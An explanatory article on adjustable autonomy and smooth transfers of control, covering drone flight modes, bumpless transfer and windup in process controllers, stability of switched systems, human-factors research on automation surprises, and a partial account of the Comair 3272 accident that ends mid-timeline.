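# Changing an agent's autonomy while it is working: why sudden transfers of control go wrong and how to make them smooth

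## What does it mean to change an agent's autonomy while it is working?

Adjustable autonomy is the capacity of a machine or program to become more or less independent while it is running. Autopilots, factory robots, driver-assistance systems and AI assistants all have it in some form. For example, a pilot disconnects the autopilot halfway down a descent. A technician steers a robot arm by hand for one awkward bolt, then lets it continue alone. A user asks a software assistant to rearrange a busy week, then tells it halfway through the task to stop cancelling meetings. In each case, whoever continues the work starts from a half-finished job. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, link failures to coordinate such changes with incidents ranging from autopilot disconnections in aviation to crashes of self-driving cars.

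### The basic terms

An agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as a drone's autopilot or a program that books travel. Its autonomy is how much it may decide and do without another party's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A program that can only do arithmetic but runs unsupervised all day has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action. An agent's autonomy can therefore change instantly while its capability stays the same.

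Authority is the recognised right to decide or act on a given matter, and an agent or person can have it without the ability to use it, or the reverse. An operator with an emergency button has the authority to stop a robot, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, points out that the button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it well. Conversely, an assistant with access to a calendar is able to cancel any meeting in it, whether or not the owner would have wanted that. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) observes that people usually specify the result they want from an agent far more clearly than who may decide what along the way.

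The joint system is the people, agents and equipment that do the work together, judged by their combined result. A handover is the whole process of passing control of a task from one party to another, and a takeover is the receiving party's part of it. Usage varies, and *When terminology hinders research*, a review of the terms in automated driving, instead treats handover and takeover as parallel processes that occur in every transition, with one party handing over while the other takes over.

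### A drone in a crosswind

Suppose a small four-rotor drone is inspecting a bridge in a steady crosswind. To stay in one place, it has to lean into the wind so that part of its thrust pushes sideways. If it leans at an angle θ and holds its height, the sideways push equals the drone's weight times tan θ, which is about 18% of its weight at 10 degrees. The drone looks motionless from the ground when an operator takes manual control.

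What happens next depends on the flight mode that the operator ends up in. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has a Stabilized mode in which centred sticks level the craft and the autopilot does nothing about drift (*Manual/Stabilized Mode (Multicopter)*). An operator who arrives in this mode with the stick near its centre unintentionally cancels the lean that was opposing the wind. The wind then accelerates the drone at about 1.7 metres per second squared, carrying it most of a metre in the first second and roughly three metres in two, which may be all the room there is beside a bridge pier. In Position mode, which PX4's *Position Mode (Multicopter)* recommends for beginners, centred sticks hold the drone at a fixed point and the autopilot keeps compensating for the wind.

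To take over safely, the operator needs to know the drone's state: its position, speed, remaining battery and mode. The operator also needs to know what correction the autopilot was applying, here a 10-degree lean. This is easy to miss because a correction that works leaves no visible error. Finally, the operator needs to know the plan and any promises in force, which can't be inferred from the drone's motion. For example, the drone may have been about to move to the next span, and someone may have assured the maintenance crew that it will stay north of the pier until noon.

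*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists six things a handover should communicate: current state, detected hazard, active task, system limitations, available actions and the time left to respond. The list is good but has no separate entry for the correction in force, so an operator could receive all six items and still level the drone and send it into the pier. It should also include promises. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software coordinating several agents keep a record of responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside its record of progress.

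### Why speed is the wrong thing to blame

A transfer of control is abrupt when it happens without enough notice, without the information the receiver needs, or without confirmation. A fast transfer can still be smooth. For example, when a PX4 drone is hovering by itself in Hold mode, the pilot can take control at once with a quick push on the stick. According to PX4's *Hold Mode (Multicopter)*, moving the stick through half its travel in about half a second is enough by default. The drone then enters Position mode, which keeps correcting for wind while the pilot flies, so control changes hands in a fraction of a second without a lurch.

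Engineers call a switch between controllers a bumpless transfer when it is arranged so that the control signal does not jump. Even PX4's Stabilized mode partly does this, because by default it rescales the throttle so that the centred stick produces the thrust the drone needs to hover. If an operator drops from Position mode into Stabilized mode with centred sticks, the drone keeps roughly the right lift but loses its lean, so a single switch can be smooth vertically and rough horizontally.

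Suppose the operator gets a sixty-second countdown before the switch to Stabilized mode, but no mention of the lean. The drone still slides downwind when the minute is up. Extra time helps only if the person taking over can use it to find out what they are missing. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, a taxonomy of handovers in automated driving, separates "sufficient" control, where the driver can steer and manage speed, from "full" control, where the driver is also completely aware of the situation. Someone who is out of the loop, having lost track of a process by not controlling it, can reach sufficient control well before full control.

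A slow transfer can also fail if nothing confirms that the recipient has taken control, and a countdown alone doesn't confirm this. If the autopilot releases the controls while the operator expects it to keep flying until told otherwise, nobody is flying the aircraft. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording who or what controlled the robot, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took control.

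The same stick movement can also put the drone in different modes, depending on conditions. If the drone has no usable position estimate when the pilot pushes the stick, PX4 selects Altitude mode, which holds height but lets the drone drift. A pilot who has practised the takeover many times in good conditions will expect the drone to hold its position.

### The kinds of change

A change to a working agent can alter its task, its permissions or who controls it. Someone may change the task by telling the drone to inspect the next span instead. The autopilot keeps flying with the same permissions, and the lean is still right for the wind, but the old plan is obsolete and somebody has to decide whether the promise to the maintenance crew still stands. Someone may instead change the permissions, for instance by requiring the drone to ask before it goes within five metres of the structure. If it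 is already at three metres, the new rule takes effect during an action that the old rule allowed. When the controlling party changes, the state, the correction and the commitments all have to reach somebody new. A single instruction can make several of these changes at once, which is one reason people underestimate its effects.

Unfinished actions are also a problem for software agents. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control of the agent's working environment or of steps in its workflow. According to the paper, both require the designer to provide a clean halt, decide whether the agent should abort at once or finish the current step, and work out how to roll back safely afterwards.

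Changes also differ in who starts them and who ends up in control. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* sorts transitions by those two questions and by whether the change is required, which yields six types. They carry over to the drone easily:

| Who starts it | Required? | Who is in control afterwards | Drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | No | Operator | The operator wants a closer look at a crack |
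| Operator | Yes | Operator | The operator sees a cable that the sensors missed |
| Operator | No | Autopilot | The operator wants a rest and selects Hold mode |
| Operator | Yes | Autopilot | The operator can no longer see the drone well enough to fly it |
| Autopilot | – | Operator | The position estimate fails and the autopilot falls back to manual flight |
| Autopilot | – | Autopilot | The radio link drops and the autopilot flies home |

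Any of these changes can come with more or less warning. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* classifies handovers to the driver as scheduled, imminent or user-initiated. A planned change at the end of an inspection leg leaves time to brief the operator, but a failed position estimate leaves almost none, and it comes when the operator's understanding of the situation is most likely to be out of date.

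The rules for giving an agent more autonomy may also differ from the rules for taking it away. In the model that Banik and Hovakimyan tested on a simulated quadrotor, control passes from human to machine only when both agree, but the human can also try to take it back alone. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, which represents how readily that person steps in. Suppose human control would reduce expected future losses by Δ, and the attempt carries a penalty *h* for the attention and risk involved. A lone override is then worth trying only when *p*Δ exceeds *h*, or equivalently when Δ exceeds *h*/*p*. If *p* is one half, the benefit has to be twice as large as it would be for an operator who always followed through. The formula helps decide when to switch but gives much less guidance on how, because it represents all the difficulty of switching by *h*, a value the designer supplies.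 Banik and Hovakimyan also leave fitting *p* to real operators for later work.

### Where the idea came from

Scales of automation are older than the idea of changing levels in the middle of a job. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Feng and colleagues propose a later scale for AI agents, with five levels in which the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Such scales describe a system's current level but not the move from one level to another, and Feng and colleagues list smooth handoffs between user and agent among their open questions.

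Robotics researchers working with NASA studied arrangements in which a robot does most of a task alone and a human takes complete control for the difficult parts (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997, *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*). They worried most about the human giving control back, because the robot has no reliable account of what changed in the meantime. The human may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot's next step depends on, or may have put a tool down at a slightly different angle. The researchers therefore kept the robot's monitoring on while the human worked. In one simulated example, the user means to grasp a light with the robot's left arm but mistakenly commands the right, which picks up a fire extinguisher. The software keeps waiting for a left-arm grasp, so the task does not move on until the user corrects the error.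 A scan of the other arm then records the extinguisher's new location.

One requirement they drew from these preliminary trials was that the level of autonomy must be adjustable during execution. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) defined an adjustably autonomous system as one that can move to one of many levels while it operates, whether a user, another system or the system itself makes the change. They wanted this because a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there for long, and a crew on the surface would have more important work than driving it across dull terrain. They used "level" to refer to how complex the commands are, how many subsystems the machine controls, when it may override a human, or how long it runs alone. For example, an astronaut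 might take control of only the camera and leave the driving to the rover.

By 1999, designers were considering whether the person receiving control was ready for it. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues (1999), in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, wanted a robot that tells a person when it needs them and waits safely until they are ready to take control. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, looked at agents that adjust their own autonomy by doing less or more than their client asked. They noticed that when a client delegates loosely, it need not know how the agent is pursuing its part, and the agent need not know the rest of the client's plan. The two can therefore be carrying out a plan that neither knows in full, and anyone who takes over has to piece it together before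 continuing.

### Murphy and Woods's three laws

In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods put smooth transfer at the centre of a general account of how people should build and use robots. They framed it as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods moved the responsibility to the people who design and deploy it. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) sets out their alternatives, which amount to this:

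1. People may not deploy a robot unless the humans and robot, as one working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that its self-protection allows a smooth transfer of control and does not conflict with the other two laws.

The third law requires a robot to act for itself, because its designers cannot foresee everything it will meet, but only in ways that let the right person take control. In Ohio State University's account, Woods gives the example of a robot at a ledge, which should refuse to drive off by accident but should do so if a human needs it to. The bridge drone may back away from the pier without asking, but it must still respond to the operator's stick as it does so, and it must not suddenly hand over control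 mid-manoeuvre.

Murphy and Woods accept that even a pilot should not be able to override some protections where events move faster than humans can react, so the human does not always have the final say. They ask designers to work out beforehand which situations require a transfer of control and to make the handover part of each party's role.

Murphy and Woods also argue that a more capable agent needs more coordination with people. A better autopilot probably needs rescuing less often, but the operator has more to learn at each handover. When somebody switches off a simple device that holds a heading, there is almost nothing to learn. A more capable agent may have replanned its route twice, be compensating for wind and a weak motor, and have agreed with another aircraft to stay below 50 metres. The operator who takes over needs to know all of this but has had little reason to follow any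 of it. Murphy and Woods made this argument in an essay, without an experiment of their own, and it does not settle whether having fewer handovers makes up for each one being harder.

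## Why can a switch do harm when both controllers are sound?

A handover can go wrong even when no person is involved. Two automatic controllers may each run a process well alone, but switching from one to the other can throw a valve wide open, and switching back and forth can drive the process further and further from its target. Control theorists call such arrangements switched systems. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, gives the example of a car with a manual gearbox, where the engaged gear determines how the car responds to the throttle and a gear change abruptly replaces one response with another. The mathematics is the same whoever does the switching. In Branicky's *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (1993), a controller, a computer or a human operator may make the choice.

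### A controller with an out-of-date memory

Suppose steam heats a tank, and a proportional-integral controller, a very common type in industry, sets the steam valve. It works from the error *e*, which is the target temperature minus the measured one, and computes the valve opening *u* as

*u* = *K* · *e* + (*K*/*T*) · ∫*e* dt

The gain *K* sets how strongly the valve responds to the present error. The second term adds up past error at a rate set by the integral time *T*. Under a constant error, it takes *T* seconds to contribute as much as the first term. The tank needs this second term because it is always losing heat. Once the temperature reaches the target, the error and the first term are both zero, so only the second term can hold the valve open. The lean that kept the bridge drone still in a crosswind is the same sort of correction, and an autopilot built this way would store it in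 its second term.

Suppose the controller has a gain of 2 and an integral time of 10 seconds. An operator takes over the valve by hand and holds it at 60% while a colleague works on the tank. For 100 seconds, the temperature stays below target by 5% of the instrument's range. The controller is still running, but it no longer moves the valve, so it can't correct the error. Its proportional term is 2 × 5% = 10%. Its integral term grows by 10% every 10 seconds and, if it started at zero, reaches 100%. The operator then switches back to automatic.

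| | Proportional term | Integral term | Computed output | Valve position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the switch | 10% | 100% | 110% | 60%, held by the operator |
| Just after, with the memory left alone | 10% | 100% | 110% | 100%, its upper limit |
| Just after, with the integral set to 50% beforehand | 10% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle row the valve jumps from 60% to fully open. The controller's equation and settings are correct, but its memory, the integral, is wrong. It has the value it would have if the controller had been opening the valve for 100 seconds and the tank had not warmed up.

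Engineers call this build-up integrator windup. It can also happen without a handover, when a controller computes 110% and the valve stops at 100%. In both cases, the process receives something other than what the controller computed (Yamé and Kinnaert, 2007, *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*). The effects of windup also outlast the first jump. Suppose the tank overheats until the error is −5%. The proportional term is now −10%, but the integral is still at least 100%, so the valve stays at 90% or more even though the tank is too hot. The integral falls by only 1% per second, so the valve takes at least another 30 seconds to get back to 60%.

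The last row shows the fix. Before the switch, software subtracts the proportional term (10%) from the actual valve position (60%) and writes the result (50%) into the integral. The controller's first output then matches the valve's current position, which makes the switch a bumpless transfer.

Cheong and Safonov, in *Bumpless Transfer for Adaptive Switching Controls*, extend the same subtraction to more complicated controllers. They split a controller into slow and fast parts. At the switch, they set the slow part so that the total output matches the last control signal, and they reset the fast part to zero to prevent a rapid kick. The calculation needs only the new controller's equations, the error and the last control signal, not a model of the process. This is useful because people often change controllers when they find that they don't understand the process well. In one simulation,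 they started with a controller that could not stabilise the process and switched after two seconds to one that could. The control signal spiked at the switch and the process output jumped with it when they left out the reset, but both moved smoothly when they included it.

### Tracking, in both directions

Resetting the integral at the last moment works if the software gets advance notice of the switch. Tracking is safer. The idle controller receives the actual valve position as an extra input and continually adjusts its integral so that its output would match that position. This keeps it ready for a switch at any time, including when an operator makes one suddenly by hand.

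The operator's manual control must also be matched to the valve before a switch. Suppose that after an hour of automatic control the valve has settled at 72%, but the manual slider is still at 60%, where the operator left it. Switching to manual makes the valve drop by 12 percentage points. The drone's centred stick in Stabilized mode was mismatched in the same way. An on-screen slider can easily follow the valve, but a physical lever needs a motor to move it or software to apply an offset.

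Yamé and Kinnaert write that designers of manual-to-automatic switches have usually made the transfer smooth in only one direction. They credit Graebe and Ahlén with pointing out that industry often needs smooth transfer in both directions, for example when engineers try out a new controller during normal production and may want to return to the old one. Graebe and Ahlén's solution was a second tracking loop, which keeps the old controller up to date while the new one works.

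With many controllers, these loops become cumbersome. Yamé and Kinnaert propose a single memory that every controller shares and that always receives the signal actually sent to the process. Each controller is then a different set of fixed multipliers applied to the same stored numbers. If the most complicated controller needs *n* stored numbers, 2*n* are enough for any number of controllers. This also stops an idle controller from drifting as the one in the tank did.

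A switch can begin smoothly and still go wrong over the next few minutes. In the tank, setting the integral to 50% removes the jump, but the temperature is still 5% below target. The integral starts climbing again at 1% per second, and unless the tank warms up, the valve will be fully open in 40 seconds. If the operator was keeping the tank cool on purpose, the controller has begun to undo that. One remedy is to reset the target as well, as a car's cruise control does when the driver presses "set" to hold the current speed. For the tank, the target would become the present temperature, the error would be zero, and the integral would have to start at 60% to avoid a jump.

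For a similar reason, Yamé and Kinnaert object to judging a transfer by whether the control signal jumps. They compare the state of the process and the incoming controller at the switch with the state they would have reached if that controller had been connected all along. Any difference sets off a disturbance, which dies away at whatever rate the new arrangement allows. If there is no difference, no disturbance follows, even if the control signal jumps. Some jumps are desirable, because the process may need a different input at once. Their test is harder to apply than checking for a jump, because it requires working out a history that did not happen, but it is closer to what the owner of the tank cares about.

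### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Good memory does not remove every danger. Suppose two quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, measure how far a process is from its target, so both should settle at zero. Each of two controllers responds only to their present values, so neither has a memory that could be out of date. With a controller connected, the rates of change of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are given by one of these matrices, in which a semicolon separates the two rows:

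*A*₁ = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1]

*A*₂ = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1]

Under *A*₁, for example, *x*₁ changes at the rate −0.1*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₂ changes at the rate −10*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂. On a graph of *x*₂ against *x*₁, either controller makes the state circle the origin clockwise about once every two seconds, along an ellipse that slowly shrinks. After one full turn, the state is at 82% of its original distance from the target. Both matrices have eigenvalues −0.1 ± 3.16i, and the negative real part means that the process settles if either controller runs without a switch.

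The ellipses are about 3.16 times as tall as they are wide under *A*₁, and about 3.16 times as wide as they are tall under *A*₂. A state that starts on the horizontal axis under *A*₁ therefore moves outwards for a quarter turn, by a factor of about 3.16 if we ignore damping, and comes back in during the next quarter turn. This does no harm if the controller stays connected long enough to bring the state back.

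Now use *A*₁ in the second and fourth quadrants of the graph and *A*₂ in the first and third. Each controller then handles only the quarter turns in which it moves the state outwards, and the other one takes over just as the inward part would begin. Damping takes off about 5% per quarter turn, which leaves growth by a factor of 3.01. If the state starts on the horizontal axis at a distance of 1, the first two seconds go like this:

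| Quadrant crossed | Controller | Distance from target at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | *A*₁ | 3.0 |
| Third | *A*₂ | 9.1 |
| Second | *A*₁ | 27.2 |
| First | *A*₂ | 82.0 |

If the quadrants are swapped, each controller handles only the inward quarter turns, and the distance after one full turn is 0.008. The two schemes use the same controllers and switch equally often, but the first leaves the process ten thousand times further from its target. TU Delft's lecture slides on hybrid systems use the unstable version with every matrix entry multiplied by ten, which only makes everything happen ten times faster.

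The switching rule doesn't have to depend on the state. Each quarter turn takes 0.497 seconds, so a timer that alternates the controllers at that interval also makes the process unstable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes that some two-dimensional systems are stable under every constant setting, including any fixed blend of the components, but become unstable under certain periodic switching. These two matrices are such a system, so testing each controller and every fixed mixture of the two beforehand would not reveal the problem.

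### How much time between switches is enough

Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, attribute this kind of instability to frequent switching, which adds energy faster than the system can absorb it. That suggests waiting longer between switches, and a short calculation gives the length of the wait.

The "energy" here need not be physical. It is a Lyapunov function, whose value is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling whenever its own controller is connected. Each controller has its own function, so the same state can have low energy under one function and high energy under the other. When control switches, the relevant function switches too, so the energy may jump even though nothing has physically moved.

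Suppose the energy decays at rate *r* between switches and each switch multiplies it by at most *m*. After a time *t* containing *N* switches, the starting energy *V*₀ has become at most

*V*₀ · *m*ᴺ · e^(−*rt*)

Now suppose that switches come on average at least τ seconds apart, apart from an allowance of *N*₀ extra switches for occasional bursts. Then *N* is at most *N*₀ + *t*/τ, and the bound becomes

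*V*₀ · *m*^(*N*₀) · e^((ln(*m*)/τ − *r*)*t*)

The energy dies away if the exponent is negative, which means that

τ > ln(*m*)/*r*

If a switch can quadruple the energy and the energy decays at 0.1 per second, the switches must average more than ln(4)/0.1 = 13.9 seconds apart. The time between switches is called the dwell time, and τ is its average. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), Hespanha and Morse proved more generally that switching among any set of stable linear systems is stable if the average dwell time is long enough, however large the burst allowance.

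However, the allowance multiplies the bound by *m*^(*N*₀), so with *m* = 4, three extra switches can raise the energy 64-fold before it dies away. If energy is proportional to the square of distance, the distance can grow eightfold. The system is still stable in the mathematical sense, but it could hit a bridge pier within that distance.

For the two matrices above, suitable energies are 10*x*₁² + *x*₂² under *A*₁ and *x*₁² + 10*x*₂² under *A*₂. Both decay at 0.2 per second, and a switch can multiply the energy by at most 10, so the formula requires an average of more than 11.5 seconds between switches. This requirement is almost exact, even though it is over twenty times the interval that caused the trouble. With a switch every 11.42 seconds, after 23 quarter turns, the state still grows by nearly 1% each time if every switch happens as the state crosses an axis.

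*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) shows that energy conditions of this sort can require a longer wait than necessary when every stay is guaranteed to last a minimum time. It also shows, by counterexample, that a time that is safe as a minimum between any two switches may be unsafe as an average. An average allows short stays as long as longer ones make up for them, and the short stays can come at a point in the cycle where switching does harm. A designer who has tested a 10-second minimum therefore needs to check again before relaxing it to a 10-second average.

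Real handovers may also include a period when nobody is effectively in control. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, give a condition that covers this. If energy grows at rate *g* during such periods, and they take up at most a fraction ρ of the time in the long run, the system remains stable when

(1 + *g*/*r*)ρ + ln(*m*)/(*r*τ) < 1

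If *m* = 4 and *r* = 0.1 as before, but the process is uncontrolled for a fifth of the time and its energy grows at 0.1 per second during those gaps, the required average time between switches rises from 13.9 to 23.1 seconds. Each handover now also counts as two switches, one into the gap and one out of it, so handovers must average more than 46 seconds apart. If the process is uncontrolled for half the time or more, no spacing satisfies the condition.

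Branicky's condition is another safeguard besides waiting, and it compares energies rather than times. Each time a controller takes over again, its energy must be lower than when it last gave up control. If this always holds, the process stays within bounds. The unstable scheme above falls far short of the condition, because each time *A*₁ returns, its energy is about 90 times higher than when it left. In practice, the condition means returning control to an earlier controller only when the process is closer to its target, by that controller's own measure, than when that controller last gave up control.

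### Separate thresholds for taking over and letting go

The obvious way to enforce a dwell time is to forbid any switch for a fixed period after the last one. But if the active controller is the wrong one, the ban keeps it connected. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems the state can then grow to infinity before the period ends, which is the kind of failure the ban was meant to prevent.

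Another approach is to use different thresholds for switching and switching back, which engineers call hysteresis. Peet's *LMI/SOS Tools for the Study of Hybrid Systems* uses the thermostat as an example. A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees might turn the heating on and off many times a minute, because small measurement errors keep crossing the line. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. If the thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, the room has to warm or cool by two degrees between switches.

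Hespanha and Morse show that hysteresis can guarantee an average dwell time without fixing a minimum one. Each controller has a model of the process, and a supervising program keeps an error score for each model's predictions, giving older errors less weight. The supervisor switches only if a rival's score is lower by a set ratio. With two controllers, squared errors that fade at 2% per second, and a rule that the rival's score must be at most a third of the current one, their formula gives an average of at least 27 seconds between switches, after an allowance for an initial burst. The supervisor can still replace the active controller at once if it suddenly does very badly.

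Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, dealt with these problems on real hardware. A motor drives a cart along a short track, and a pendulum hangs from the cart on a hinge. The task is to swing the pendulum up and balance it upside down. Peet explains that no single continuous control law can bring the pendulum upright from every position, so designers switch from a law that adds energy to the swing to one that balances the pendulum at the top.

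Xu and Tran used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a controller for each job in simulation. The balancing controller worked on the real cart straight away and could recover from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The first swing-up controller broke the cart's plastic wheels in less than two seconds. At one point it took the motor from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in two hundredths of a second. The fault was within one controller, and Xu and Tran dealt with it by smoothing the commands and retraining. But chattering between two controllers could produce the same sort of rapid reversals, which can damage a machine.

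For the handoff, Xu and Tran first let the balancing controller take over only from states in its region of attraction, the set of states from which an earlier analysis had shown it could recover. The pendulum's angle alone does not determine whether a state is in this region, because the pendulum can swing through the upright position too fast to catch. When they scored their simulations, they counted the pendulum as "near upright" only if its rotation and the cart's position and speed were also within limits.

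The first rule was too strict, because the cart still had plenty of track outside those limits. Xu and Tran widened them and made the switching signal fall more slowly when the pendulum left the region than it rose when the pendulum entered, so a brief excursion does not return control to the swing-up controller. They describe this behaviour as "hysteresis-like", although they did not set two fixed angles or a minimum time. A simpler version would let the balancing controller take over within 10 degrees of upright and keep control until the pendulum was more than 20 degrees away.

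The pendulum typically took 15 to 40 seconds to go from hanging down to balancing steadily. When a harder tap knocked it over, the swing-up controller took over again, raised the pendulum and returned it to the balancing controller. The arrangement can therefore work, but it is less clear how much the separate entry and exit behaviour contributed, because Xu and Tran found their settings by tuning and report no trial against a single threshold. Only one of the swing-up controllers they trained succeeded on the real cart, and they describe the evidence as coming from a limited campaign. Another controller, which had done well in simulation, swung the pendulum for 200 seconds without ever reaching the region where the handoff could happen, so no switching rule could have helped.

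The entry threshold is for judging whether the receiving controller can succeed from the present state, which a designer can estimate beforehand. The exit threshold is for judging whether that controller has lost control or has only briefly performed badly. A system that uses one threshold for both has to treat a controller that is wobbling but recovering the same way as one that should never have taken over.

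### A memory that nobody can set

All these methods rely on numbers that an engineer can read, calculate or change. The tank controller's memory is a single number, which software can instantly set to 50%. A person who has lost track of the process has no such number to set. Yamé and Kinnaert's test uses the state the incoming controller would be in if it had been connected all along, and for a person that means knowing everything they would have noticed if they had been steering. The dwell-time formula is also hard to apply to a person, because it assumes that *m* and *r* have known limits. How much a person disturbs the process on taking over, and how quickly they settle it, depend on what they know at the time.

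Removing the bump can even make this worse. An engineer could smooth the drone's handover by shifting the stick's neutral point so that a centred stick commands the 10-degree lean. The drone would then stay in place as the operator took over, and the operator might not realise there was any wind. When the wind dropped, the drone would accelerate sideways with the stick centred, and the operator would have to work out why. Even if software transfers the lean to the stick, the operator still has to learn that it is there and what it is for.

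## Why do people struggle when control reaches them suddenly?

A person who takes over a process needs time to understand it by watching it and working with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that some operators who ran industrial plants by hand came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. This gave them time to predict what would happen, such as which temperature was about to rise, and decide what to do about it. An operator who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

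### The ironies of automation

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder, which is the irony in Bainbridge's title. Designers automate the parts they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner. If it starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own adjustments.

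Even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one, and the owner may have installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than people do.

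These problems all get worse at the moment of takeover. Something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs extra skill and a light workload, but is likely to be less skilled and busier than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, but later accidents and experiments fit the argument well.

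### Automation surprises

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on pilot surveys, incident reports and simulator flights to describe "automation surprises", in which an aircraft does something its crew did not expect, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend. The misunderstanding usually starts earlier, perhaps when the autopilot changes mode by itself or applies a pilot's entry according to a mode the pilot has forgotten about. Crews rarely notice this from their displays, so they usually find out when the aircraft does something unexpected, and by then they may have little time to recover.

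Woods and Sarter find that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person.
2. The person's understanding of how the automation works has gaps.
3. The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

When a drone loses its position estimate and drops into manual flight, whether the operator is caught out depends on whether they know the drone can do this and whether the controls make the change hard to miss. A small mode label in the corner of a screen is weak feedback, even if it is accurate. Woods and Sarter distinguish between data that is available and data that people can easily interpret, and one pilot told them that changes creep in "unless you stare at it".

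Their escalation principle explains why surprises tend to come at bad times. The more trouble a process is in, or the faster events move, the more people have to monitor, work out and tell one another. If the automation also needs attention in unusual situations, because someone has to reprogram it or work out which mode it is in, that extra work comes when people are already busiest. A handover caused by a failure is therefore harder than the same handover during a quiet period, even with the same person and controls.

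### How a hidden correction makes a handover late

Automation can also hide the problem that causes a handover until the handover happens. Suppose a fault pulls an aircraft to the left with a force that starts at zero and grows by one unit per second, and the autopilot can push back with up to 20 units. For 20 seconds the aircraft flies straight, so a pilot who is only watching the horizon sees nothing wrong. A pilot steering by hand would feel the effort increase. If they noticed it at five units, they would have 15 seconds to act before the controls reached the 20-unit limit.

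If the autopilot stays connected when it reaches its limit, the aircraft begins to drift gently, because the fault is only slightly stronger than the correction. If it disconnects, the pilot gets the full 20 units of pull at once, so a fault that grew gradually feels sudden. A stronger autopilot with a 40-unit limit would fly straight for twice as long and then leave the pilot with twice the pull. The extra strength would be worthwhile if most faults went away before reaching 40 units, but it would make the remaining handovers worse.

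People struggle partly because automation can compensate silently for a failure. Bainbridge wrote that this can "camouflage" the failure until the trend is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual corrections and "fail obviously". Gradual decline is often considered a strength in people, but it makes a machine's failure harder to spot. Woods and Sarter call the result of silent compensation a bumpy transfer of control, in which the crew takes over too late or unprepared and the aircraft lurches. In one of their examples, ice reduces the lift on one wing more than on the other.

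### Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120 was approaching Detroit through cloud and light snow. The first officer was flying with the autopilot on, and the captain was handling the radio. A thin, rough layer of ice was probably building up on the front edges of the wings, according to *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The pilots may not have been able to see the ice. They had not switched on the inflatable rubber strips that break ice off the wings, which was consistent with their airline's procedures to wait until enough ice had formed.

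An air traffic controller told them to slow to 150 knots, and they accepted without extending the flaps, which would have given them more margin above the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift. The controller then told them to turn left. The flight recorders show what happened next, with times measured from the moment the autopilot disconnected:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −19 seconds | The aircraft begins its left turn |
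| −14 seconds | The bank reaches 23 degrees at 156 knots. The autopilot starts turning the control wheel right, but the bank keeps steepening |
| −8 seconds | Engine power begins to rise from idle |
| −7 seconds | The right engine begins to produce more turning force than the left |
| −3 seconds | The captain draws the first officer's attention to the low-speed indicator |
| 0 | The bank passes 45 degrees at 146 knots, and the autopilot disconnects |
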